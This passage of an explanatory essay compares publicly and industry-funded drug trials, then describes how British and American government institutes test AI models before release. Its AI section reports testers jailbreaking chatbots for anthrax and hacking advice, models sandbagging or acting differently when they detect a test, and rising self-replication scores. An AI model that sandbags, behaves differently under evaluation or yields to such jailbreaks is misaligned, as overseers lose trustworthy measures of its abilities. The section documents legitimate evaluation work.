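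CUtLASS was much smaller than CATIE but answered its main question more clearly, because Jones and colleagues had specified in advance how large a difference would matter, and their confidence interval excluded a difference that large. They recruited fewer than the 254 patients they had hoped for, which left the trial with 75% power. Recruitment became harder as psychiatrists grew more convinced that the newer drugs were better.

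The main weakness was that many patients switched drug classes. Critics writing on the medical website MDedge pointed out that 43% of the older-drug group were taking newer drugs by the end of the year. The intention-to-treat analysis still counted them under the older class, which can hide a real difference. Jones and colleagues had checked for this by excluding everyone who changed class in the first 12 weeks. The older drugs' lead at 12 weeks then grew from 2.0 to 3.0 points but was still not statistically significant. That check does not cover switching in the other nine months, and people who switch may differ from those who do not.

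The critics also objected that more patients assigned to newer drugs had responded poorly to earlier treatment. In the newer-drug group, 88% had entered the trial at least partly because of poor response, compared with 70% in the older-drug group. Jones and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis and found that patients who had entered because of side effects did no better or worse than the rest.

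The second CUtLASS trial suggests the design could detect a real difference. It assigned 136 patients who had responded poorly to at least two drugs to clozapine or another second-generation drug. After a year, symptoms had improved significantly more on clozapine, and patients preferred it.

In CUtLASS, care cost an average of £18,800 per patient over the year in the older-drug group and £20,100 in the newer-drug group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Antipsychotics accounted for only 2.1% and 3.8% of these totals, because most of the money went on hospital stays. In CATIE, the newer drugs' prices were high enough to make perphenazine clearly cheaper overall.

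A public funder can have its own interest in a result. The NHS pays for the drugs, so it stood to save money if the older ones did as well as the new ones, as Peter Jones and colleagues acknowledged. They said that any bias they had was toward the new drugs, and that the result surprised them. Jones and Thomas Barnes, two of the lead investigators, had both worked as consultants for drug companies, Jones for Eli Lilly and Janssen-Cilag among others. Jones later said doctors had been "beguiled" by the new drugs.

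### The criticisms of CATIE

Critics first objected to the doses. Nasrallah, who had been an investigator at one of CATIE's sites, suggested that olanzapine came out ahead partly because its dose was closer to the best one. His article came out of a meeting partly funded by Pfizer, the maker of ziprasidone, but the dosing figures support his point about olanzapine. CATIE allowed up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, above the standard maximum of 20 mg, while it capped every other drug at or below its standard maximum. Patients on olanzapine took 20.1 mg a day on average, compared with 14 mg in ordinary American practice.

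The risperidone dose also looks low, averaging 3.9 mg, just under the best range of 4 to 8 mg. On every drug, at least 40% of patients reached the highest dose allowed, and the share was largest for ziprasidone (48%) and quetiapine (44%). Lieberman and colleagues conceded that these two drugs might need higher doses than the FDA had approved.

They replied that the dose ranges came from the manufacturers' advice and prescribing records, and that the average doses were broadly similar to those in ordinary care. The 2011 commentary adds that no study since had shown clearly better results at other doses. The criticism weakens the case for olanzapine over the other newer drugs more than the case for perphenazine, which was capped at 32 mg, half the standard maximum.

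Olanzapine may also have had an advantage because 23% of the patients assigned to it were already taking it as their only antipsychotic when they joined, so they did not have to change drugs. Only 5% of the quetiapine group were already on quetiapine alone, and nobody was on ziprasidone. Lieberman and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for the earlier drug.

The high rate of stopping raised doubts about using it as a measure. Critics called it too unspecific, since patients stop for many reasons, some of which have little to do with the drug. Of the 1,061 who stopped in phase 1, 340 stopped because the drug was not working well enough and 213 because of side effects. The largest group, 428, stopped by their own decision, which leaves the reason unclear.

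The investigators answered that people who drop out of treatment in ordinary care often do so because of symptoms or side effects. Patients who stopped for any reason had a lower quality of life than those who finished, and lower than their own at the start of the trial. In studies of prescribing records from state Medicaid programmes, Québec and the US veterans' health system, patients gave up new antipsychotics even sooner. A high rate of stopping was therefore normal for these drugs rather than a failure of the trial.

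The commentary also stresses that stopping a drug did not mean leaving the study. Of the 192 patients who stopped perphenazine, 115 accepted another random assignment in the next phase, but only 21 of the 77 who had stopped by their own decision did. CATIE's comparisons of symptoms over time therefore rely on a shrinking group of patients, and its investigators had to assume that the missing patients' symptoms would have followed a predictable pattern.

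The most serious gap in the evidence from CATIE and CUtLASS is tardive dyskinesia, which can take years to appear. Neither trial had the power to compare the drugs on it. Patients who already had the condition could not receive perphenazine in CATIE. The rest had taken antipsychotics for about 14 years without developing it, so they were probably at lower risk than people starting treatment. *What CATIE found* (2008), the investigators' overview of the trial, acknowledges that the results may not apply to patients at high risk. Lewis and Lieberman argue that doctors have to weigh this danger of the older drugs against the metabolic harm from some of the newer ones, but an 18-month trial is too short to show which is worse over a lifetime. They also argue that the newer drugs may not be as free of tardive dyskinesia as people once thought.

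Both trials also studied people who had been ill for years, so they provide little evidence about which drug to try first. Their results depend on how doctors used the older drugs. Lewis and Lieberman recommend first-generation drugs only "if carefully prescribed", which means using moderate doses and avoiding the most potent drugs. A third trial, by a Veterans Affairs research group, had compared haloperidol with olanzapine in 309 patients, adding medicines to prevent haloperidol's movement side effects. After a year, olanzapine had no advantage in symptoms, quality of life or overall extrapyramidal symptoms, although it caused less restlessness. This suggests careful use mattered more than the choice of drug.

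### Later meta-analyses

*Second-Generation versus First-Generation Antipsychotic Drugs for Schizophrenia* (Leucht et al., 2009), the largest later comparison of the two generations, pooled 150 double-blind trials. It broadly supported CATIE and CUtLASS but found some differences between drugs. Four of the nine newer drugs (clozapine, amisulpride, olanzapine and risperidone) reduced symptoms more than the older drugs did, while the other five, including quetiapine and ziprasidone, did not. The newer drugs caused fewer extrapyramidal symptoms than haloperidol, but only a few clearly caused fewer than the milder first-generation drugs.

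The meta-analysis comparing newer with older drugs agrees with CATIE on olanzapine, quetiapine and ziprasidone. It found an advantage of only 0.13 standard deviations for risperidone. A trial would need more than 900 patients in each group to have 80% power to detect that difference, and CATIE had 333 on risperidone. Some of the advantage may also reflect sponsorship bias, because many of the pooled trials were short and company-funded. The meta-analysis comparing newer drugs with one another also put olanzapine ahead of risperidone and quetiapine, as CATIE did.

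Second-generation antipsychotics differ from one another in effectiveness and side effects about as much as they differ from the older ones, and neither meta-analysis supports treating "second-generation" as a mark of quality.

### What changed in practice

CATIE drew wide attention. A *New York Times* editorial said that the country was "wasting billions of dollars on heavily marketed drugs" that had never beaten cheaper ones in direct comparisons. Within about five years, other papers had cited the main report more than 1,600 times. The trial's leaders saw two US laws as signs of growing demand for comparative research. A 2009 act funded the infrastructure to produce and share such studies, and the 2010 health reform created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to plan them.

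Prescribing changed much less. The 2011 commentary tracks patients with schizophrenia or a closely related illness in New York State's Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes. From 2006, perphenazine and similar first-generation drugs remained rare. Use of clozapine, which had clearly worked best for patients whom other drugs had failed, did not increase. Quetiapine became more common, although 82% of the patients assigned to it in phase 1 had stopped taking it.

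Olanzapine use declined. CATIE's findings on weight gain may have contributed, but doctors already had other evidence of this side effect. Risperidone use also declined, even though a cheap generic had become available. Meanwhile, use of paliperidone, which the body makes from risperidone and which was still under patent, grew considerably. As with chlorthalidone after ALLHAT, no company had a reason to promote the cheap alternative.

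## Later public comparisons and how often they reverse industry results, 2007–2022

ALLHAT and CATIE are famous partly because their results surprised people. Public trials that confirm what doctors already believe attract less attention, so these two may make reversals of industry rankings seem more common than they are. Later public trials, and surveys that sort large numbers of trials by funder, give a fairer picture.

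### Congress pays for comparative research

Comparative effectiveness research weighs the benefits and harms of treatments that doctors choose between, in the kinds of patients they normally see. In 2009 Congress gave the NIH, AHRQ and HHS $1.1 billion for this research through the economic stimulus law. Congress also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to name the most important questions, and the institute listed 100 priority topics.

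The 2010 health reform created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an independent non-profit funded partly by a fee on health insurance plans. PCORI pays for studies and publishes the results, but the law forbids it to use cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a threshold for deciding which care is cost-effective or recommended.

A QALY is a year of life, counted as less than a full year if the person is in poor health. If a drug costs $20,000 more than its rival and gives a patient an extra quarter of a QALY, it costs $80,000 per QALY gained. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares such figures with a limit when it advises the NHS on what to buy. The law bars PCORI from doing this and Medicare from using such a threshold to decide what it covers. Supporters of the ban argue that QALYs undervalue the lives of disabled people. When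 Congress renewed PCORI for ten years in 2019, it allowed the institute to study the economic burden of treatments but kept the ban.

The restriction matters most when a comparative trial shows neither drug to be better, because price is then often the main reason to choose one over the other.

### Avastin against Lucentis

The National Eye Institute, part of the NIH, had started a comparison of this kind before either law passed. It compared two Genentech drugs, Lucentis (ranibizumab) and Avastin (bevacizumab), as treatments for wet macular degeneration, the leading cause of legal blindness in the United States. In this disease, abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina, and both drugs block the signal that makes those vessels grow. Avastin is an older cancer drug, and the FDA approved Lucentis for macular degeneration in 2006.

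An eye injection uses a tiny part of a vial of Avastin, so a dose costs about $50, compared with $2,000 for Lucentis, according to Penn Medicine, whose university coordinated the trial. Eye doctors began injecting Avastin while they waited for Lucentis, and it quickly became the most common treatment. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but no large trial had tested Avastin in the eye. Genentech had tested Lucentis against a sham injection and an older treatment, and had little reason to test it against Avastin, its own cheaper product.

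The Comparison of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials (CATT) received public funding in January 2007 and enrolled 1,208 patients at 44 US centres. Investigators randomly assigned each patient to one of the two drugs and to injections either monthly or only when an examination showed active disease. The primary outcome was the one-year change in how many letters a patient could read on an eye chart. Unlike ALLHAT and CATIE, CATT was a non-inferiority trial from the start, with a margin of five letters, or one line of the chart. The table excludes one centre that seriously violated the protocol.

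| Drug and schedule | Letters gained after one year | Retina free of fluid after one year | Drug cost per patient, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucentis monthly | 8.5 | 44% | $23,400 |
| Avastin monthly | 8.0 | 26% | $595 |
| Lucentis as needed | 6.8 | 24% | $13,800 |
| Avastin as needed | 5.9 | 19% | $385 |

On either schedule, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lay within five letters, so the investigators could call them equivalent. They could not call Avastin given as needed equivalent to either drug given monthly. Martin, Maguire and colleagues report similar two-year results in *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Treatment of Neovascular Age-related Macular Degeneration*. Patients on Avastin gained 1.4 fewer letters than those on Lucentis (95% confidence interval from 3.7 fewer to 0.8 more). Patients treated as needed gained 2.4 fewer letters than those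 treated monthly, so the schedule mattered at least as much as the drug. Lucentis dried the retina more often, but this surrogate advantage did not produce clearly better sight.

CATT's safety results were less reassuring for Avastin, the cheap drug. Over two years, 39.9% of patients on Avastin had a serious adverse event, usually a hospital stay, compared with 31.7% on Lucentis (risk ratio 1.30, 1.07 to 1.57). Deaths, heart attacks and strokes were about equally common in both groups. Doctors had not linked most of the extra events to this type of drug, and patients who received fewer injections had more serious adverse events in the first year. Both findings make a direct effect of Avastin less likely, but CATT was too small to rule one out. A later meta-analysis, *Bevacizumab and ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration*, reported that the other randomised trials had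 not found the excess. *Anti-vascular endothelial growth factor for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* pooled eight trials with 3,140 patients and found a difference in eyesight of about half a letter after a year, which was not statistically significant.

About 250,000 Americans a year were receiving treatment for the disease. At CATT's prices, a year of monthly injections for all of them would have cost about $5.9 billion with Lucentis and $150 million with Avastin. But CATT did not reverse an industry result, because no company trial had shown that Lucentis was better than Avastin. Most doctors were already using Avastin, and the trial gave them evidence to support that choice.

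### Four drugs to add to metformin

Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and many patients later need a second. The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), also part of the NIH, compared four of the options in a trial called GRADE. The trial began in 2013 at 36 US centres, according to NIDDK's *How Do Different Type 2 Diabetes Medications Perform in Combination with Metformin?*

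The investigators enrolled 5,047 people who had had diabetes for less than ten years, were taking metformin and had moderately raised blood sugar. They randomly assigned about 1,260 to each drug and followed them for an average of five years. The primary outcome was a glycated haemoglobin level of 7.0% or higher, meaning the treatment was no longer keeping blood sugar at its target. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, but this was less likely to distort the results because a blood test measured the outcome.

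The table shows the main result and two others. The main result comes from 2 Minute Medicine's *Glargine and liraglutide are effective glucose lowering medications in type 2 diabetes*, and the cardiovascular rates come from Nathan, Lachin and colleagues (2022), in *Glycemia Reduction in Type 2 Diabetes*. The last column shows the risk of losing control of blood sugar, gaining weight or having hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). It comes from a later analysis that ACP Diabetes Monthly's *Liraglutide had best outcomes in trial of second-line therapies added to metformin* (2024) summarises.

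| Drug | FDA approval | Lost control of blood sugar, per 100 patients a year | Any cardiovascular disease, per 100 patients a year | Combined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liraglutide (injection) | 2010 | 26.1 | 1.4 | 60.3% |
| Insulin glargine (injection) | 2000 | 26.5 | 1.9 | 71.9% |
| Glimepiride (pill) | 1995 | 30.4 | 1.9 | 81.4% |
| Sitagliptin (pill) | 2006 | 38.1 | 2.0 | 69.6% |

Liraglutide, the newest drug, matched insulin glargine on blood sugar and did better than all three other drugs on the other two measures. Sitagliptin, the second newest, was the worst at controlling blood sugar. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports a hazard ratio of 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76) for liraglutide against sitagliptin. Liraglutide's advantage was modest, since 71% of all patients lost control of their blood sugar during the trial.

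Even in a public trial, the choice of outcome can change how drugs rank. Glimepiride controlled blood sugar better than sitagliptin but ranked well below it when the outcome also included weight gain and hypoglycaemia.

The evidence on heart disease is weaker. The hazard ratio for any cardiovascular disease on liraglutide, compared with the other three drugs together, was 0.7 (0.6 to 0.9), but Nathan and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The groups did not differ in deaths or in major events such as heart attacks and strokes. The rate they report implies only about 250 major events in the whole trial, less than a tenth of the number of coronary deaths and heart attacks in ALLHAT. However, Novo Nordisk, which makes liraglutide, had already compared it with a placebo in 9,340 high-risk patients in the LEADER trial (2016) and found 13% fewer major events.

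Novo Nordisk had also paid for an earlier trial of liraglutide against sitagliptin. *Choosing between GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and DPP-4 Inhibitors*, a review, reports that glycated haemoglobin in that trial fell by 1.24 or 1.5 percentage points on liraglutide, depending on the dose, and by 0.9 on sitagliptin. GRADE, whose funder had no stake in either drug, also ranked liraglutide above sitagliptin.

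Price still affected the advice that doctors drew from GRADE. In their commentary in ACP Diabetes Monthly's *Glargine and liraglutide improved glycemic outcomes at 5 y* (2023), Brown and Donato preferred liraglutide for well-insured patients who would accept an injection, and questioned the use of sitagliptin at about $500 a month. They considered glimepiride, which is cheap, still useful for patients without access to better drugs, although 2.2% of those taking it had severe hypoglycaemia, the highest rate among the four drugs.

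### How often the new treatment wins

Government trials that compare one drug with another are rare. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl (2012), in *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, examined 1,035 US studies registered between 2007 and 2010 on 15 of the Institute of Medicine's priority topics. Only 231 (22%) compared the experimental treatment with another active one. Of these, 76 compared one drug with another, and the main funder was industry for 46, a non-profit organisation for 22 and government for eight. Governments and non-profit organisations were the main funders of 72% of the 231, but many of those studies compared procedures or ways of changing behaviour.

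Comparative studies also favoured new treatments less often. Among studies with results, eight of 23 comparative studies favoured the experimental treatment, compared with 66 of 84 studies that used a placebo or no control group. The gap remained after Bourgeois and colleagues adjusted for funding source, though 23 studies are too few to give a reliable rate.

*Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 late-stage trials of cancer treatments by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with 77 by a public body, the Clinical Trials Group of the National Cancer Institute of Canada, all from 1980 to 2010. Some trials made more than one comparison. GSK had agreed in 2004, when it settled a lawsuit by New York State, to post the results of all its trials, so the researchers could include unpublished ones and avoid the selective publication that Oostrom found among psychiatric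 drugs.

The primary outcome significantly favoured the new treatment in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian group's, but investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% and 44%. Investigators in both sets declared success nearly twice as often as the primary outcome supported it, so enthusiasm for new treatments was not confined to the company.

The average benefit of new treatments in GSK's trials shrank towards zero over time, while the Canadian group's stayed about the same, and in the last decade the two were comparable. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell why. Early successes such as the anti-nausea drug ondansetron may have been hard to repeat, or criticism of company trials may have led GSK to design stricter ones. The study covers only one company, so the trend may not hold for the industry.

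The standard treatment did significantly better than the new one in only five of the Canadian group's 84 comparisons and one of GSK's 50. In 58 of the Canadian comparisons there was no significant difference. CATIE's finding of no significant difference between perphenazine and three newer drugs is therefore typical, while ALLHAT's finding that newer drugs were worse for heart failure is unusual. Some of the trials that found no difference may have been too small to detect one.

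Company-funded trials end in draws that disappoint the sponsor far less often than publicly funded trials do. *Head-to-Head Randomized Trials Are Mostly Industry Sponsored and Almost Always Favor the Industry Sponsor* (Flacco et al., 2015) analysed 319 head-to-head trials published in 2011. Companies funded 182 of them, which included 82% of the patients. Industry funding raised the odds of a favourable result 2.8-fold (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Non-inferiority designs also raised the odds, and 55 of the 57 company-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials reached the result the sponsor wanted. Only three of the 182 compared rival companies' drugs with funding from both companies.

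Flacco's survey and the others cannot show how often a public trial reverses a company's ranking, because that would require pairs of trials on the same drugs, one publicly funded and one funded by a company. Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drugs comes closest, and in it the ranking clearly depended on who funded the trial.

### Whether public and company trials ask different questions

The gap in success rates might have an innocent explanation. Companies often test whether a new drug works at all, while public bodies more often test which of two working treatments is better. Trials of the first kind are more likely to produce a clear positive result.

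The cancer trials support this explanation. Survival was the primary outcome in 48% of the Canadian group's comparisons but only 6% of GSK's. Tests of anti-nausea drugs, where a large effect is easier to show than longer life, made up 74% of GSK's comparisons and 17% of the Canadian group's. When Djulbegovic and colleagues looked only at anti-nausea drugs, the new treatments did about equally well under both funders (odds ratios of 0.52 for GSK and 0.55 for the Canadian group, with values below 1 favouring the new treatment). For overall survival, the odds ratio was 0.91 for both.

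The gap between the two groups' results also depended on the comparator. In trials against a placebo or no treatment, all 11 of GSK's comparisons were significant, but only 3 of the Canadian group's 10 were. In trials against an active treatment, the average benefit no longer differed significantly between the two groups, although GSK's investigators still judged the new treatment superior more often.

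Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, found a similar pattern in drugs made from living organisms. In 157 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020, the primary outcome was significant in 85% of company-funded trials and 67% of the others. Among trials with an active comparator, the figures were 85% and 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. Few of these trials lacked company funding, so the subgroup does not prove that funding stops mattering when the comparator is a real rival.

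Flacco's results suggest otherwise, because every trial in that survey was head-to-head and the funder still made a large difference. The two surveys may disagree partly because Djulbegovic and colleagues left out non-inferiority trials, which companies almost never lose. Differences in the questions studied therefore explain much of the gap in success rates, but probably not all of it.

Company trials can still be biased even when they ask different questions from public trials, because the company chooses the question. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that a randomised trial is justified only when its result is uncertain, and GSK's 11 wins in 11 placebo trials suggest that those trials did not meet this standard. They also describe the opposing view, that a company should filter out weak drugs early, so a high success rate in late trials is a sign of efficient research. That is a fair defence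 of testing a new drug against a placebo before approval, but such trials do not help a doctor choose between two approved drugs.

### What limits public trials

Public trials are expensive, and their funders sometimes save money in ways that weaken the trials. In ALLHAT and CATIE, the manufacturers donated the drugs. In CATT, Medicare and other insurers paid for Lucentis, while the trial bought the Avastin, so Lucentis appeared on patients' insurance paperwork but Avastin did not. When the trial ended, 48% of patients on Lucentis and 25% of those on Avastin correctly identified their drug. The staff who tested patients' eyesight did not know which drug each patient received, which limits the bias, but patients who know their drug may try harder or report more problems.

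Publicly funded comparisons are also slow. Bourgeois and colleagues found that comparative studies funded mainly by government were planned to last a median of three years, a year longer than industry's, and to enrol about half as many patients. Enrolment was lower partly because many of these were behavioural studies. Large drug trials take longer. GRADE began recruiting in 2013 and published its main results in September 2022.

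GRADE's investigators left out SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys remove sugar from the blood and reached the US market after planning for the trial had begun. These drugs have since become one of the most important alternatives, and US guidelines now recommend them, alongside liraglutide's class, for patients with cardiovascular or chronic kidney disease. GRADE's results still apply to people at low risk of heart disease, but many doctors now face a different question. ALLHAT had the same problem with angiotensin-receptor blockers, while CATIE's investigators avoided it by adding ziprasidone partway through the trial.

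Researchers have tried to get answers sooner from existing records. The study *Emulating the GRADE trial using real world data* used insurance claims to imitate the trial before its results came out. Like the trial, it found that liraglutide controlled blood sugar better than glimepiride or sitagliptin. But patients had not received their drugs at random, and only 251 of the 8,252 people in the sample had started on insulin glargine, so the researchers dropped that group. The trial was limited too, because only about 20% of the adults in the database who started one of the four drugs would have qualified for it.

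The US government had a financial interest in CATT's result, as the NHS did in CUtLASS's. The National Eye Institute belongs to the same federal department as Medicare, which stood to save a great deal if Avastin matched Lucentis. The trials show little sign of bias towards cheap drugs. CATT prominently reported a higher rate of serious adverse events with Avastin, and GRADE found that an expensive drug did best.

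A government's financial interest may have more effect on which trials get funded. It has most to gain from testing an expensive drug that it suspects is no better than a cheap one, and little reason to test one whose advantage is already clear. If public funders choose their trials this way, new drugs will fail to beat older ones more often in public trials than in a random sample of comparisons.

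## Government institutes begin testing AI models, 2023–2025

ALLHAT, CATIE and the trials that followed them tested drugs already on sale, so the investigators could buy any drug its maker would not donate. Government testers usually want to examine an AI model before its release, when only the company that built it can give them access.

### What developers report about their own models

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on such models. Leading developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a document that reports their test results and their judgement of the model's safety.

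A typical card gives the model's scores on mathematics and programming tests. It also reports whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and whether it misleads its users. The company then decides whether the model is capable enough that the company's safety policy calls for stronger protections.

The company's staff run most of these tests, sometimes with outside specialists the company picks. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that developers followed no common standard and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

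A drug company wants its trials to show a large effect, but an AI developer's incentives are more mixed. High programming scores help sell a model, but high hacking scores can delay its release or force the company to add expensive protections, so a company may gain by testing dangerous abilities less thoroughly. Dangerous abilities can also be good publicity. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. The announcement also advertised the model's abilities to customers.

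### Proposals to test AI like drugs

Several people had suggested drug regulation as a model before any government tested AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar case in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (*Wired*, 2019). At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed AI widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute later examined the comparison at length in *Safe before Sale* (2023), as did the AI Now Institute in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

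These proposals were mostly modeled on the FDA, which can keep a product off the market. ALLHAT's investigators did not have that power, and neither do the institutes that governments later created.

### The British institute

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The aim, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to stop developers "marking their own homework".

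DSIT limited AISI's role from the beginning. The institute was not a regulator, its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

Access was voluntary too. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and DSIT said it would seek the same for the institute. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that by the end of 2025 the government had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with AISI, and that AISI had a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

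AISI is a directorate of DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so ministers can change what it works on. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists its new priorities, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been among the harms it was founded to examine. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change, and AISI continued to study some social effects, such as political persuasion.

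The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to use AI to help the British economy grow. The British government therefore has an interest of its own, as the NHS did in CUtLASS. It needs to stay on good terms with the companies whose models AISI tests, to attract investment and to keep its access to those models.

DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. A single year's budget, about $80 million, is more than the total cost of CATIE, before adjusting for inflation. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's latest annual report.

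Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. This was stricter than the approach in ALLHAT, where most of the steering committee disclosed financial links to Pfizer and stayed on.

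About a year after its founding, the AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that independent testers can verify what companies claim about a model's abilities and safety, partly because they have no commercial stake and can choose which risks to examine. But it considered the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because a user with more time or better tools might succeed.

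### The American institute

At about the same time, the United States founded its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine rival countries' models for hidden vulnerabilities and guard against "burdensome and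 unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Those last two tasks give CAISI a reason to judge foreign models more harshly than American ones. Its measurements may still be accurate, but its choice of models and comparisons deserves the same scrutiny as a drug company's choice of comparator.

CAISI also had no law protecting it from reorganisation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By that November the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it had no permanent director. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI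 safety*.

### How a test before release works

AISI's staff start work before they receive a model, because it may arrive shortly before its release. They write down the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons and the kinds of conclusion they expect to draw, and senior researchers review the plan and a draft of the report. Like naming a primary outcome before a drug trial, planning in advance makes it harder to build a report around whichever result is most striking. Outsiders cannot check the final report against the plan, however, because AISI keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot train their models to answer the test questions.

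Once a company agrees to a test, it gives AISI access to a version of the model. AISI assigns code names to the company and the exercise, and shares the information only with staff who need it. AISI asks for more access than an ordinary customer gets, including a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. Without this access, a refusal could hide an ability. AISI also wants to talk to the company's own testers and see their results.

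The first tests measure ability, and AISI plans them in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Another AI model grades written answers against experts' marking instructions.
- **Tier 2:** one to two weeks of work by hand if the first results look worrying, including new ways of getting the model to perform and some testing by experts.
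- **Tier 3:** several weeks of intensive work after a large jump in ability. It can include "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as an internet search.

AISI interprets the scores by comparing each model with human experts, novices or other models. It described this system as an ideal it was still working towards.

The effort testers put into getting the best from a model can affect the result as much as the dose does in a drug trial. Testers can give the model better instructions, more software tools, or another try after a mistake. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, without changing the model itself, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their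 methods on the same tasks they use to score it, so AISI keeps separate tasks for the two purposes.

In a second group of tests, which examines safeguards, testers try to make the model help with something it should refuse. In May 2026, *The New York Times* watched four AISI experts use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

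Testers also look at how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. One worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently. Hiding the test from the model is the nearest equivalent to blinding patients in a drug trial, and it does not always work.

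AISI then reports its findings to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses and let AISI test the model again. The company decides whether to release the model. AISI publishes only some of its results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive details, as techUK (2024), a trade association, explained. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

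### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results after both had gone on sale. Raconteur, a business magazine, summarises the British findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models on biological research and led in engineering and reasoning, but AISI found several ways to get round its safeguards. o1 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, but did worse at general reasoning and coding, partly because it had trouble using the tools it was given.

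The o1 result could reflect the test conditions as well as the model. If a new model cannot use a tester's software properly, its score may be a poor measure of what it could do with software designed for it, much as a trial that gives too low a dose is a poor measure of how well a drug works at its best dose.

Both companies objected that the two institutes used different tests. Different methods make scores hard to compare, but two independent tests that agree are stronger evidence than one test run twice.

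### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first broad account of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It covers two years of testing and more than 30 models. The table shows how the best models' results changed.

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
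| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with the score of PhD-level experts | about 40% lower (2022) | about 60% higher |

Experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, which puts the best models at about 61%. Such questions are a surrogate outcome, because a person can answer them and still fail in a laboratory. In more direct evidence from AISI, people without a scientific background who used AI models to plan an experiment for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

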